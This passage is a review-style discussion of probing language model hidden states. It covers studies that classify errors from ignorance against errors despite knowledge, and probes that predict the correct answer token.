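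Some evidence suggests that missing and inaccessible facts also differ internally. In their earlier study of ignorance and error, Simhi and colleagues trained linear classifiers on hidden states to distinguish correct answers, errors despite knowledge, and errors from ignorance. The classifiers were only moderately accurate, though well above the 33 per cent expected by chance. They worked best when the prompt had led the model into error by continuing from an earlier mistake, so some of that accuracy may reflect the prompt.

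A probe that predicts the answer itself would be a more direct test than one that predicts correctness. Ravfogel and colleagues trained such probes on the subject's hidden state in three pretrained models. On one benchmark, the probes ranked the first token of the right answer above every other token for 53 to 55 per cent of the facts, while always choosing the most common answer was right for 14 to 18 per cent. The test covered only facts the models knew. Running it on facts a model gets wrong would show how often the subject's state contains the right answer even though the model gives a different one.
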